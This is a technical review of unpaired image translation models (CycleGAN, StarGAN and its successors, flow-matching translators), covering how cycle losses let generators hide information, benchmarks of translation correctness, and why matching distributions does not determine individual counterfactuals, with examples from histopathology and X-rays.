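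Chu and colleagues found the code by amplifying the contrast around each pixel, which revealed a fine pattern in parts of the generated map that had looked blank. They then added random noise to maps before translating them back. Noise with a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, so most of the information lay in faint differences between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression, which tends to discard such differences, destroyed the reconstruction.

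CycleGAN can learn steganography, which means hiding information inside an ordinary-looking image. Both generators train on the round trip, so one can learn to add a pattern that the other learns to decode. As training went on, Chu and colleagues could make the second generator produce a photograph of their choice with smaller and smaller changes to a map. A low reconstruction error therefore shows only that the information survives somewhere in the pixels.

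Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, also found the effect in two other unpaired translators, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle-consistency loss. In one of their examples, CycleGAN translated a video-game street scene into a map of labelled regions and marked a car as building and tree, but still reconstructed the car perfectly from that map.

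To measure the hiding, they replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, which removes faint patterns, and recorded how much the reconstruction error increased. For aerial photographs, the error increased by 21.8 with ordinary CycleGAN and by 12.3 when they added noise to each translated image during training, before translating it back. It increased by 7.5 with a second remedy, an extra discriminator that receives an image together with its reconstruction and learns to identify the reconstruction. That model was also trained with a much lower weight on the cycle-consistency loss, which may explain part of the improvement.

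Hiding information in a translation is most useful when one domain contains detail that the other lacks, as photographs do compared with maps. Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of it in translations between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, where each image has a single counterpart. CycleGAN's reconstructions were about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a model trained with noise. This is weak evidence on its own, because training with noise should reduce sensitivity anyway. But the model trained with noise also had a lower translation error, 22.2 compared with CycleGAN's 32.5, which suggests that the hidden signal had made CycleGAN's translations worse.

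None of these experiments included StarGAN, but its reconstruction loss creates the same incentive. The return pass receives the original hospital's label, but this label does not specify the patch's exact original shade. If shades vary within that hospital, the translated patch must carry the missing information for the reconstruction error to be low. A tumour classifier might then respond to a pattern that pathologists cannot see.

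Noise, blurring and compression all disrupt hidden signals. In *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small network instead divides the generator's internal representation into features that have a counterpart in the other domain and features that do not. Only the matched features go into the translated image, while the unmatched ones go straight to the return generator. In one test, the training maps contained place names, which aerial photographs cannot show. StegoGAN's root-mean-square error against the true maps was 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN.

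### Translating an image into its own domain

In same-domain translation, the correct output is the input itself, so errors are easy to see. In *Learning Fixed Points in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Rahman Siddiquee, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used a StarGAN trained on CelebA to translate faces to the hair colours they already had. The model added a moustache to one face and altered the hair colour of four others. It also changed skin colour, both in this test and in translations meant to change only hair, gender or age.

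In one case, a woman's blond hair moved closer to the dataset's average blond. The domain classification loss is a plausible explanation. If more typical hair raises the classifier's probability for "blond" from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the hair was already blond. The cycle-consistency loss does not prevent this as long as the second pass can restore the original shade.

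Their modified network, Fixed-Point GAN, translates every training image twice, once into a randomly chosen domain and once into its own. StarGAN's three losses apply to both translations. The translation into the image's own domain also incurs a conditional identity loss:

L_id = E[‖G(x, c′) − x‖₁]

As before, c′ is the image's own label. Unlike the cycle-consistency loss, this term compares the original directly with the translated image, so it penalizes a change even if a second pass could undo it. The term is zero when the target is any other domain. If it applied when turning black hair blond, it would penalize the change in hair color and work against the domain classification loss. Training needs the source label for this term, but a user still supplies only an image and a target label.

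The identity loss rules out the generator H, which mirrors everything, unless every image is symmetric. A generator could still mirror patches only when their hospital changes. It would flip a patch when translating it from the second hospital to the fourth and flip it back on the return, but leave a patch from the second hospital unchanged when the target was also the second hospital. It would need to recognise whether a patch already belonged to the target hospital, which the colours usually make possible. Under the earlier assumptions, all four of its losses would equal those of the correct translator.

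Rahman Siddiquee and colleagues argue that same-domain training also encourages the generator to make the smallest sufficient change when the target domain differs from the input's. Any such benefit must come from sharing network weights between the two tasks, because no term in the loss compares a cross-domain translation with its input.

### Detecting disease by removing it

On CelebA, Fixed-Point GAN reduced the average L1 distance between input and output in same-domain translation to 0.36, from 2.40 for StarGAN. A network with the same architecture, trained only to reproduce its input, reached 0.11. Cross-domain translation improved less. A classifier of 40 facial attributes was 94.5% accurate on real photographs, 92.31% on Fixed-Point GAN's translations and 90.82% on StarGAN's.

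The medical experiments used same-domain translation to find disease. Rahman Siddiquee and colleagues trained the network on images labelled only as diseased or healthy, then translated every test image into the healthy domain and subtracted the result from the original. The difference should be zero for a healthy image and show the location of the disease in a diseased one. They used the largest difference at any pixel as the image's disease score.

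They tested this on computer-generated brain scans with tumours, training on 5,827 slices from 40 patients and testing on 1,461 slices from ten others. They also tested it on CT images of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. An existing program marked suspicious spots in 121 CT scans, and the researchers cropped a small image around each one. The training set had 434 images with clots and 3,406 without, and the test set had 253 with clots and 2,162 without.

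The results below are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Fixed-Point GAN uses both same-domain training and a generator that outputs a map of changes to add to the input. The researchers tested each modification separately.

| Model | Brain lesions | Pulmonary embolism |
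|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.4611 | 0.8832 |
| StarGAN with change map | 0.5246 | 0.8603 |
| StarGAN with same-domain training | 0.9980 | 0.9216 |
| Fixed-Point GAN (both) | 0.9831 | 0.9668 |

StarGAN did no better than guessing on the brain scans because it altered healthy brains as well as diseased ones. Same-domain training accounts for all of Fixed-Point GAN's improvement on these scans. At one false alarm per image, StarGAN located 13.6% of lesions and Fixed-Point GAN located 84.5%. On real scans, with only six test patients, Fixed-Point GAN found more lesions overall than competing methods but did worse when few false alarms were allowed.

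For embolism, same-domain training alone accounts for less than half of the gain over StarGAN. Adding the change map raised the AUC from 0.9216 to 0.9668, so Rahman Siddiquee and colleagues understate its importance for this task when they call its contribution minor. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, reached 0.8879. StarGAN did much better on embolism than on brain lesions, and the researchers attribute this to the clot always being at the centre of the image.

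Neither StarGAN nor Fixed-Point GAN could completely remove large objects such as brain lesions or sunglasses. With sunglasses, StarGAN changed only the area around the frames, while Fixed-Point GAN tended to fill in the face and put eyes in roughly the right place but left parts of the glasses behind. Partial removal is enough to detect a lesion, since any visible difference between the input and output reveals it, but not to produce a picture of the same brain without disease. The cycle-consistency loss may contribute to the problem, because the generator must restore the same lesion in the same place when it translates the image back, and a visible remnant makes that easier.

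### How strongly to penalise change

A stronger penalty on change protects content, but it can block the change the user wants. Rahman Siddiquee and colleagues gave their identity loss a weight of 10 for faces, 1 for embolism and 0.1 for brain scans. This loss applies only to same-domain translation, so it never directly opposes a change of domain, but it can do so indirectly. If the generator misclassifies a scan with a large lesion as healthy, it leaves the scan unchanged.

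Moriakov and colleagues also tested an identity loss, which in their definition compares an image with its translation into the other domain and so penalises mirroring directly. At a weight of 10, flipping the outputs raised the total loss from 0.46 to 2.31, a far wider gap than without the penalty. But the loss also penalises the differences between T1 and FLAIR images that the translator is supposed to create. Closeness to the real FLAIR images hardly improved, from 23.8 decibels without the penalty to between 24.0 and 24.6 with it. When domains differ greatly, the weight has to be small, which leaves many wrong solutions with almost as low a loss as the right one. The researchers therefore advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

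Slides from two hospitals are much more alike than two types of brain scan, so a translator for them can use a stronger penalty. A pixel-by-pixel penalty still works poorly, because changing the stain alters the colour of nearly every pixel while the cells stay where they are. Newer methods therefore compare features that a pretrained network extracts from the images. *CycleDiff* (2025) adds such a comparison because the cycle-consistency loss did not recover all of the texture and structure. However, the added loss compares the original with its reconstruction, so it does not directly constrain the translated image either.

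*UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to the translation itself. It blends the original gradually into the translated image and penalises changes in the features at each location along the way. A mirrored output would score badly, since most locations would have different content. The penalty has a weight of only 0.05, against 1 for each of the other losses. The main results measure how closely the translated images match the target domain as a group, and UniCycleFlow had the best average of the methods compared. These measures do not show whether each image kept its own content.

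## Later translators and the attributes they change

StarGAN has no random input, so it produces only one blond version of any photograph. Its label for blond hair is a one or a zero, which can't specify the shade. In *StarGAN v2* (2019), Choi and colleagues replaced the label with a style code, a list of numbers that describes a particular look within a domain.

StarGAN v2 used fewer domain labels than the original StarGAN. CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, was divided only into men and women. AFHQ, a collection of animal faces assembled for the paper, was divided into cats, dogs and wildlife. Hair colour, which had defined domains in the original experiments, now counted as style, along with hairstyle, makeup and beards. The model had to learn to separate these properties from content such as pose without labels for them.

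### Style codes

A style code can come from either of two networks. The mapping network, F, turns a list of random numbers z into a code for domain y, written F_y(z), and new numbers give a new code. The style encoder, E, extracts a code from a reference image. Both networks have a separate output for each domain, so every code is specific to one domain and the generator no longer needs a label. With tissue slides, a user could choose a reference patch from the fourth hospital to give the output that patch's shade.

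The discriminator also has one output per domain. Each output learns to distinguish real images of its own domain from generated ones, which makes StarGAN's domain classification loss unnecessary. Two new losses make the generator use the style code:

L_sty = E[‖s − E_y(G(x, s))‖₁]

L_ds = E[‖G(x, s₁) − G(x, s₂)‖₁]

The style reconstruction loss is low when the encoder can recover the code s from the translated image, which would be impossible if the generator ignored the code. Training raises the diversity loss rather than lowering it, which rewards the generator for producing different images from two codes, s₁ and s₂, of the same domain. Earlier versions of this loss divided by the distance between the two lists of random numbers. When that distance was small, the loss became huge, so Choi and colleagues dropped the division.

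A cycle-consistency loss remains, but the return pass now receives the style code of the original image. The code can carry the original's exact shade, which should make the generator less likely to hide that information in the translated image. However, the loss now protects only properties that the code leaves out, because the generator can remove a property recorded in the code from the translated image and still restore it on the return pass.

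### Adaptive instance normalisation

What a style code can easily change depends on how it enters the generator. StarGAN v2 uses adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a technique from artistic style transfer, in which a network repaints a photograph in the manner of a given picture. AdaIN starts with the instance normalisation that StarGAN already used. As De Mitri and colleagues explain, it then applies a new scale and shift computed from the style:

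AdaIN(h) = a · (h − μ(h)) / σ(h) + b

Here h is one channel of the generator's internal representation, and μ(h) and σ(h) are its mean and standard deviation across the image. The values a and b come from the style code and are the same at every position, so if a channel responds to red, a larger b makes the whole picture redder. AdaIN can strengthen or weaken a channel's pattern, but it can't move the pattern or add something to just one corner of the picture.

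AdaIN applies the same scale and shift at every position in a channel, which makes global changes of colour and texture easy. Later layers can still produce local changes by combining channels. StarGAN v2, for example, can replace an entire hairstyle, sometimes drawing ears that the original hair covered. SPADE, a related technique for generating images from maps of labelled regions, lets the scale and shift vary by position.

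### Realism and variety

Choi and colleagues measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a pretrained network finds in two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. They started from the original StarGAN, trained on men and women, and added one component at a time. The original had an FID of 98.4 and did little more to the example face than apply makeup. Giving the discriminator a separate output for each domain reduced the FID to 91.4, and making training more stable and adding AdaIN reduced it to 80.5.

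Feeding random numbers directly into the generator reduced the FID to 32.3, but Choi and colleagues attribute this drop entirely to a change in the number of output images. The random numbers mostly varied properties common to both domains, such as colour. Replacing them with style codes reduced the FID to 17.1, and adding the diversity loss reduced it to 13.7.

The finished model had a lower FID than three earlier translators that could also produce varied outputs. The earlier models handle only two domains at a time, so the researchers trained them separately for each pair.

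| Model | CelebA-HQ, random code | CelebA-HQ, reference image | AFHQ, random code | AFHQ, reference image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIT | 31.4 | 107.1 | 41.5 | 223.9 |
| DRIT | 52.1 | 53.3 | 95.6 | 114.8 |
| MSGAN | 33.1 | 39.6 | 61.4 | 69.8 |
| StarGAN v2 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 19.8 |

Real training and test photographs differ by 14.8 on CelebA-HQ and 12.9 on AFHQ. There were too few test images for a precise comparison, so StarGAN v2's score of 13.7 on CelebA-HQ doesn't mean its faces are more realistic than photographs. Its outputs were also the most varied in three of the four settings. In the fourth, AFHQ with random codes, MUNIT and MSGAN scored higher for variety, but Choi and colleagues suspect visual flaws inflated those scores.

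Neither measure involves checking the output against the input, so a program that returned the reference image untouched would score well on both.

### A benchmark with known answers

To measure correctness, a researcher has to know which attributes should change, and for most pairs of image collections nobody knows. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, in *Evaluation of Correctness in Unsupervised Many-to-Many Image Translation* (2022), solved this by building their own domains from labelled datasets. An attribute that varies in both domains is content, and the output should take it from the input. An attribute that varies in one domain and is fixed in the other is domain-specific. If it varies in the target domain, the output should take it from a second image, the guide.

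The face dataset CelebA-D has 24,661 photographs of men and 29,627 of women. It includes only men with black hair, who vary in age, smile and facial hair. The women are all young and smiling and have no facial hair, but their hair colour varies. Suppose the input is a blond woman with glasses and the guide is an older, unsmiling man with a beard and no glasses. The correct output is an older, unsmiling man with a beard, glasses and black hair. His age, expression and beard come from the guide, his glasses come from the input, and his hair is black because every man in the dataset has black hair.

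The 18 shared attributes include glasses, hats, narrow eyes and pale skin. At least one, five-o'clock shadow, seems misplaced, because the researchers had selected the women for having no facial hair.

A classifier then reads the attributes of each output. Let a and b be the values of one attribute in the input and the guide, and ŷ its value in the output. The two main scores are:

content kept = P(ŷ = a | a ≠ b)

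domain-specific attribute transferred = P(ŷ = b | a ≠ b)

Both measures count only the cases in which the input and guide differ. If both people wear glasses, glasses in the output don't reveal which image they came from. A program that copies the input therefore scores 100% for content and 0% for transfer, and one that copies the guide scores the reverse. For a yes-or-no attribute that is equally common in both domains, a randomly chosen face matches the input in half of these cases, so random output scores 50% on both measures.

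A third score measures how often the output has the right value for an attribute that is fixed in the target domain, such as gender, when the input had the wrong one. This is an average over attributes, so 94% does not mean that 94% of images had every attribute right. The overall score averages the content and transfer scores over both directions.

### Hair colour succeeds and beards fail

Bashkirova and colleagues tested StarGAN v2 and several other models on CelebA-D. In the table, MUNITX is their improved version of MUNIT, and all figures are percentages.

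| Model | Target domain reached | Hair colour transferred (to women) | Age, smile and facial hair transferred (to men) | Content kept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN v2 | 94.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| MUNITX | 81.4 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| MUNIT | 79.7 | 43.0 | 21.5 | 56.2 | 44.2 |
| DRIT++ | 87.8 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 53.3 | 45.2 |
| Random real image from target domain | 96.0 | 42.3 | 37.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 |
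| Copy of the input | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Copy of the guide | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

StarGAN v2 scores no better overall than a program that copies either image. It transferred hair colour well but scored only 24.7% on men's attributes, below the 37.3% for a random photograph of a man. This is possible because the researchers built the dataset so that every woman is young, smiling and beardless, and the input and guide therefore differ only when the guide is older, unsmiling or bearded. A random man often has these traits, but StarGAN v2's men usually kept the woman's youth and smile and had no beard.

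The 2021 version of *Evaluation of Correctness in Unsupervised Many-to-Many Image Translation* reports scores for each attribute. When the guide image showed a blond person, StarGAN v2 produced blond hair 83% of the time. When it showed an unsmiling man, the model removed the woman's smile 22% of the time. The model added beards in 28% of the cases that required them, goatees in 4% and moustaches in 2%.

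StarGAN v2's average content score, 47.7%, is only 4.3 points above that of a random woman or man, but results vary widely between attributes. The output followed the input on glasses in 78% of cases and on narrow eyes in 71%. It did so on pale skin in 35% and on wavy hair in 21%, so StarGAN v2 usually took these two from the guide. The researchers separately measured head pose, which isn't among the 18 attributes, and found that the output's head angle differed from the input's by about a third as much as in random pairs of faces.

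The classifier was about 92% accurate on real photographs, and its errors add noise to all these figures. To limit the effect, Bashkirova and colleagues used its predictions for the input and guide images as well, instead of the original labels.

### Colour, shape and position

On faces, StarGAN v2 took colours from the guide and kept the input's pose, which fits the way AdaIN works. On CelebA-D this was partly correct, because women's hair colour was domain-specific. The benchmark needs cases in which colour is content to show whether the model inferred this from the data or always takes colour from the guide.

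Bashkirova and colleagues used 3D-Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated scenes that each contain a single object. They made the object's shape and colour vary in both domains, so a correct translation keeps them. Wall and floor colour varied only in the first domain, and size and viewing angle only in the second. StarGAN v2 transferred wall and floor colour 89% of the time, but it kept the object's colour only 5% of the time, below the 10% expected by chance with ten colours. MUNIT, which also uses AdaIN, transferred wall and floor colour perfectly but kept the object's colour less than 1% of the time. Both models seem to have treated all colour as domain-specific.

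Bashkirova and colleagues conclude that AdaIN models treat colour and texture as domain-specific and spatial properties as content, regardless of which attributes the domains actually share. Their results support the claim about colour better than the claim about spatial properties. StarGAN v2 kept the object's shape in only 12% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. MUNIT transferred size 88% of the time and viewing angle 65%, although both are spatial. In SynAction, a dataset of computer-generated people in various poses, where pose was content, MUNIT kept the pose 98% of the time, but StarGAN v2 kept it only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

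Human judgements on 3D-Shapes agreed with the automatic scores. Participants compared specific attributes, such as the object's colour, instead of judging the image as a whole. They found that StarGAN v2 kept content 10.5% of the time, close to the automatic score of 8.3%, so a faulty classifier probably does not explain the lost shapes.

A translator that tends to change colour is useful for tissue slides when staining is the only difference between hospitals, but it could do harm when colour carries diagnostic information. Cancerous nuclei often stain darker than normal ones at every hospital, so darkness is partly content. A model that takes all colour from the guide image might remove that difference. The benchmark included neither hospital data nor the original StarGAN, which takes no guide image.

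Replacing AdaIN would not fully solve the problem. DRIT++, which doesn't use it, preserved glasses and hats better on CelebA-D but was much worse at transferring hair colour. More generally, according to *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026), a model's representations of content and style can become arbitrarily entangled without paired data. Researchers have usually ruled this out by assuming that content and style are statistically independent. That assumption fails if, for example, a hospital with a distinctive stain also treats more advanced cancers. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) notes that some earlier guarantees also required many domains.

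### MedShift and flow matching

Many recent translators use flow matching instead of a GAN. Training blends a real image with random noise, from pure noise at time t = 0 to the real image at t = 1. A network learns the velocity, the direction and speed of change at each stage of the blend. Following the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 turns fresh noise into a new image. The loss is a squared error, so there is no discriminator and no adversarial training to cause instability.

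Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *MedShift*, used this method to build a single translator for several kinds of X-ray. Like StarGAN, the model receives a domain label. To translate an image x, it runs the flow backwards from t = 1 to an intermediate time τ under the source label, then forwards again under the target label:

z = x − ∫ v(x_t, source, t) dt

x̂ = z + ∫ v(x_t, target, t) dt

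Both integrals run from τ to 1, v is the learned velocity and x̂ is the translation. The backward pass makes the image noisier. Caetano and colleagues plotted these intermediate states and found that simulated and real X-rays, which are clearly separate at t = 1, begin to overlap as t decreases. The forward pass then restores detail in the style of the target domain. The process runs in the compressed representation of a pretrained autoencoder, which saves computation.

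MedShift has no cycle-consistency loss. If the source and target labels are the same, the second integral reverses the first, so translation should return the original image apart from numerical error. StarGAN doesn't guarantee this, but unlike MedShift, it doesn't require each image's source label.

The user controls how much the image changes by choosing τ. A high value leaves most of the image alone, and a low value allows larger changes to everything, including the anatomy. Choosing τ doesn't identify which attributes are content.

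### Results on skull X-rays

Caetano and colleagues created a dataset called X-DigiSkull to test the model. A simulator produced 5,832 views of a digital head at each of two radiation doses, and a clinical X-ray machine took about 2,185 images of a physical model of a skull at each of three doses. The dataset has five domains, but the experiments cover only one translation, from high-dose simulated images to normal-dose real ones. The researchers leave translation among several classes to future work, so the results don't show how well one model handles many domains.

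The MedShift paper compares its model with four others, but not with StarGAN or StarGAN v2. Hierarchy Flow is an invertible network that uses AdaIN. CycleGAN-Turbo adapts a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and trains it with CycleGAN's losses. SDEdit adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Z-STAR also uses a diffusion model, and transfers style without further training. In the table, CFID is a variant of FID that measures distance from the real X-rays, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares each output with its input. The table shows each competitor at a setting that gave its best average rank, which combines realism and structure.

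| Model | CFID (lower is better) | SSIM with the input | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 262.56 | 1.00 | – |
| Hierarchy Flow | 253.59 | 0.99 | 6.5 |
| Z-STAR | 205.26 | 0.90 | 7 |
| SDEdit | 190.12 | 0.78 | 6.5 |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 147.39 | 0.56 | 6.5 |
| MedShift, τ = 0.6 | 201.72 | 0.91 | 5.5 |
| MedShift, τ = 0.45 | 195.17 | 0.85 | 6 |
| MedShift, τ = 0.3 | 171.59 | 0.75 | 6.5 |

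MedShift offers a better compromise between resembling real X-rays and preserving the structure of the original image. At τ = 0.3, its outputs were much closer to real X-rays than SDEdit's, with only slightly less structural similarity. At τ = 0.6, it was barely ahead of Z-STAR on either measure. CycleGAN-Turbo had the best CFID, which contradicts Caetano and colleagues' conclusion that MedShift consistently outperformed all these models on distribution matching. However, CycleGAN-Turbo added features that were not in the original. MedShift is also about a quarter of CycleGAN-Turbo's size, though it takes 0.45 to 0.77 seconds per image instead of 0.06.

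The average rank is a weak measure of success. Across the 13 settings compared, a program that returned every image unchanged would rank first for structure and last for realism, for an average rank of about 7, which is close to most of the scores in the table.

SSIM penalises both necessary changes and mistakes, so it can't distinguish between them. The dataset also has no exact target images for comparison. The digital head comes from a clinical case and the physical skull is a separate object, so even two images from the same angle probably show different anatomy. Perfect distribution matching would then turn one person's skull into the other's. At τ = 0.3, the researchers saw structures in some outputs that were not in the original.

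### Newer ways to specify content

*PRISM* (Yoshai and Shaked, August 2026) is also a label-conditioned flow-matching model, but it replaces the single control with a gate that has a separate value for each feature at each position. A pretrained network measures how far each patch of the input is from the average features of the target domain. Training then encourages the gate to keep patches that resemble the target and change those that don't.

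Defining content by its resemblance to the target is questionable. If tumours are rare in the target domain, a tumour patch may look unusual there and be changed. PRISM's medical version counters this with a loss that penalizes translations that change a diagnostic classifier's prediction. That classifier was trained only on permanent sections, the standard slides made from preserved tissue. The input here is a frozen section, a quicker and rougher slide made during surgery, so the classifier might misclassify it even before translation.

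The user also decides in advance how much of the structure to preserve. For tasks such as turning day into night, PRISM starts from an AdaIN version of the input, which keeps the spatial pattern and replaces the overall appearance. For turning cats into dogs, it starts from an equal blend of that version and noise. In an experiment on cats, increasing the AdaIN component from none to full worsened the FID from 75.3 to 124.2 but raised similarity to the input cat from 0.189 to 0.639. PRISM still relies on the assumption that layout is content and colour is style, but the user can weaken it for each task.

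Users can also describe the desired change in text. *Language-Grounded Multi-Domain Image Translation via Semantic Difference Guidance* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes LACE, a diffusion model that takes a source description and a target description, such as "cloudy" and "sunny". LACE computes a prediction under each description and applies the difference, with an adjustable strength for each attribute. Attributes described the same way in both contribute no difference. On CelebA, LACE's human rating was 0.91 for one change and 0.92 for three, while the rating of IP-Adapter, the best competitor for single changes, fell from 0.88 to 0.52. The method requires changes that people can name, so it can't be used for an unknown difference between two hospitals.

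Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, instead use labels for what must stay the same. To turn photographs into cartoon faces, they require one flow to match men's photographs with male cartoons and women's with female ones. For images from two hospitals, the fixed label might be the diagnosis, if both hospitals had recorded it.

### Tests of correctness since 2022

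None of these four models has been tested on the 2022 benchmark. Only part of it would apply to MedShift and LACE, since they don't use a guide image to transfer attributes from. Their content scores would still be informative, because the benchmark's datasets specify what should stay the same.

Shrestha and Fu tested their method against a known correct mapping only on artificial clusters of points. Its average error was 2.42 in two dimensions, compared with 9.86 for the better of two simpler flow-matching methods, and 3.20 in three dimensions, compared with 9.99. For the cartoon faces, they judged by eye whether the translation had preserved the content, and also used an automatic similarity score.

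As a partial check on PRISM, Yoshai and Shaked translated frozen sections of breast tissue to look like permanent ones and counted the cell nuclei before and after. The number shouldn't change, so the ideal ratio is 1. PRISM's ratio was 0.93, CycleGAN's was 1.44, and a diffusion method called EGSDE produced more than three times the original number. The count can be correct even when the nuclei are wrong, since a model might delete one nucleus and add another. On a score that compares the nuclei themselves, PRISM reached 0.582, lower than CycleGAN (0.605) and another GAN called CUT (0.691). Yoshai and Shaked attribute the higher scores to those models changing the images too little.

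Other researchers measure whether a translated image remains useful for some task. *Semantically Robust Unsupervised Image Translation for Paired Remote Sensing Images* (2025) states that no good metric exists for how well translation preserves meaning, and measures how well a program can detect changes between satellite images after translation. *FlowEO* (2025), a flow-matching translator for satellite images, includes a similar test based on labelling regions of the ground. A good result suggests that the features needed for the task survived, but gives little information about the rest of the image.

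A more direct test is to compare each translation with a real image of the same subject. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) does this for medical scans, using about 950 aligned pairs of magnetic resonance and CT volumes. Unlike the 2022 benchmark, this test needs no list of attributes, but a single error score doesn't show which attributes went wrong. Yoshai and Shaked could have run a similar test with PRISM. One of their tasks was to add stain to images of unstained skin tissue, and they had aligned images of the same tissue after real staining, but they used these only as a visual reference and calculated no error against them.

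## Why matching distributions does not determine an individual counterfactual

A translated image can look like a real example of the target domain and still be the wrong translation of its input. This can happen, for example, when a network matches inputs to target images at random.

### What a domain counterfactual is

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals for Invertible Latent Causal Models*, write the domain counterfactual as a probability:

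p(X_{D=d′} | X = x, D = d)

Here x is the observed image, d is its domain, and X_{D=d′} is the image that would have resulted if the domain had been d′. Finding this counterfactual image first requires inferring from x everything about the case that does not depend on the domain, such as the arrangement of the cells. The mechanisms of domain d, such as its staining procedure, are then replaced with those of d′, and the image is produced again with everything else unchanged. A realistic image of the target domain only has to be probable under p(X | D = d′), which does not involve x.

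A counterfactual is identifiable if all the causal models that fit the observed data produce the same result for it. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, argue that without identifiability, a generated counterfactual is only a statistical prediction and can't support a causal claim. Matching distributions does not make a counterfactual identifiable, even for images that consist of two numbers.

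### Many perfect translators

Suppose we describe each patch by two numbers, the darkness of its stain and the average size of its nuclei, both measured relative to the source hospital's average. At the source hospital, the two numbers are independent and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1, so the patches form a round cloud centred at (0, 0). The target hospital's cloud has the same shape but is centred at (5, 0) because its stain is darker.

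Kulinski and Inouye point out that infinitely many maps turn one such cloud into the other:

T(x) = μ₂ + R(x − μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two centres and R is any rotation. Rotating a round cloud about its centre leaves the cloud as a whole unchanged, and the shift then moves it onto the target. A patch at (1, 0), slightly darker than average for the source hospital, ends up in a different place under each rotation:

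| Rotation | (1, 0) goes to | What the translated patch looks like at the target hospital | Mean squared distance moved, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0) | Darker than average, nuclei of average size | 25 |
| Quarter turn | (5, 1) | Average darkness, larger nuclei than average | 29 |
| Half turn | (4, 0) | Paler than average, nuclei of average size | 33 |

No discriminator can distinguish the three translated clouds from the target cloud, because all three match it exactly. The cycle-consistency loss doesn't help either, because each map has an exact inverse:

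T⁻¹(y) = μ₁ + R⁻¹(y − μ₂)

For the quarter turn, subtracting (5, 0) from (5, 1) gives (0, 1), and a quarter turn in the opposite direction gives (1, 0), the original patch. The same reversal works for every patch and rotation, so the reconstruction error is always zero. If the hospitals differ only in darkness, the mean squared error is 4 for the quarter turn and 8 for the half turn, but CycleGAN's losses are as low for these maps as for the correct one. StarGAN's single generator would also have to identify which cloud each patch came from. Only about 0.6% of patches lie closer to the other hospital's centre, so its losses could come close to their minimum for any rotation.

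The problem remains for real images, even though they do not form round clouds. Moriakov and colleagues considered images that an invertible network can generate from Gaussian noise. Any rotation of the noise then rearranges the images without changing how common each kind is. The rearrangement need not look like a rotation, or like any symmetry a person would notice, such as the mirror image discussed earlier. With fewer assumptions, *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves that a continuous rearrangement of this kind exists whenever the images have a continuous probability density that is positive throughout a region without holes. These results show that wrong solutions exist, but not that a particular network will learn one.

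### Moving each image as little as possible

Optimal transport picks one map by adding a preference for small changes. Among all the maps that match the target distribution, it chooses the one with the lowest average cost, usually the squared distance between each point and its translation:

minimise E[‖x − T(x)‖²], subject to T(x) having the target distribution

In the example, a map that rotates by the angle θ before shifting moves points by a mean squared distance of 25 + 4(1 − cos θ). This is smallest at θ = 0, so the optimal transport map is the plain shift, which sends (1, 0) to (6, 0). Brenier's theorem guarantees a unique optimal map for squared distance under fairly general conditions.

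Changing an individual as little as possible gives poor counterfactuals unless the translated group must also match the target group. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, describe a man who asks what he would be like as a woman. Changing only his recorded gender yields a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg, which is unusual. Optimal transport requires the translated men, as a group, to have the same distribution of heights and weights as real women. The paper also shows that the counterfactuals from optimal transport coincide with those of certain causal models, including linear models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

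Outside such models, the map that moves points least can be wrong. Suppose the target hospital's software gives darker stains lower numbers. The correct map is (x₁, x₂) → (5 − x₁, x₂), which sends (1, 0) to (4, 0). Optimal transport still sends it to (6, 0), because the two clouds are unchanged. The optimal map also depends on how distance is measured. A small tumour may occupy few pixels, so erasing it can be a smaller change than correcting the colour of the whole patch.

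De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport to map random noise to an image, with a separate map for each setting of the image's known causes. They prove that this gives a unique counterfactual if the noise is independent of those causes and certain other conditions hold. If the hospital is one of the causes, a referral centre that receives the most difficult cases would violate independence unless the model also includes case severity.

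Kulinski and Inouye note that, in practice, computing optimal transport directly from samples is feasible only for thousands of images, and that the result can be a poor approximation when each image has many dimensions. StarGAN's losses contain no transport cost, so its training does not explicitly favour the smallest change.

### When one domain has fewer tumours

Differences in prevalence cause a more direct conflict between matching and correctness. Suppose half of the source hospital's patches show a tumour but only a tenth of the target hospital's do. Of 1,000 source patches, 500 contain tumours. If the translated patches match the target distribution perfectly, only 100 of them can contain tumours, so the translator must erase at least 400. In general, for N images:

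tumours erased − tumours invented = N × (source rate − target rate)

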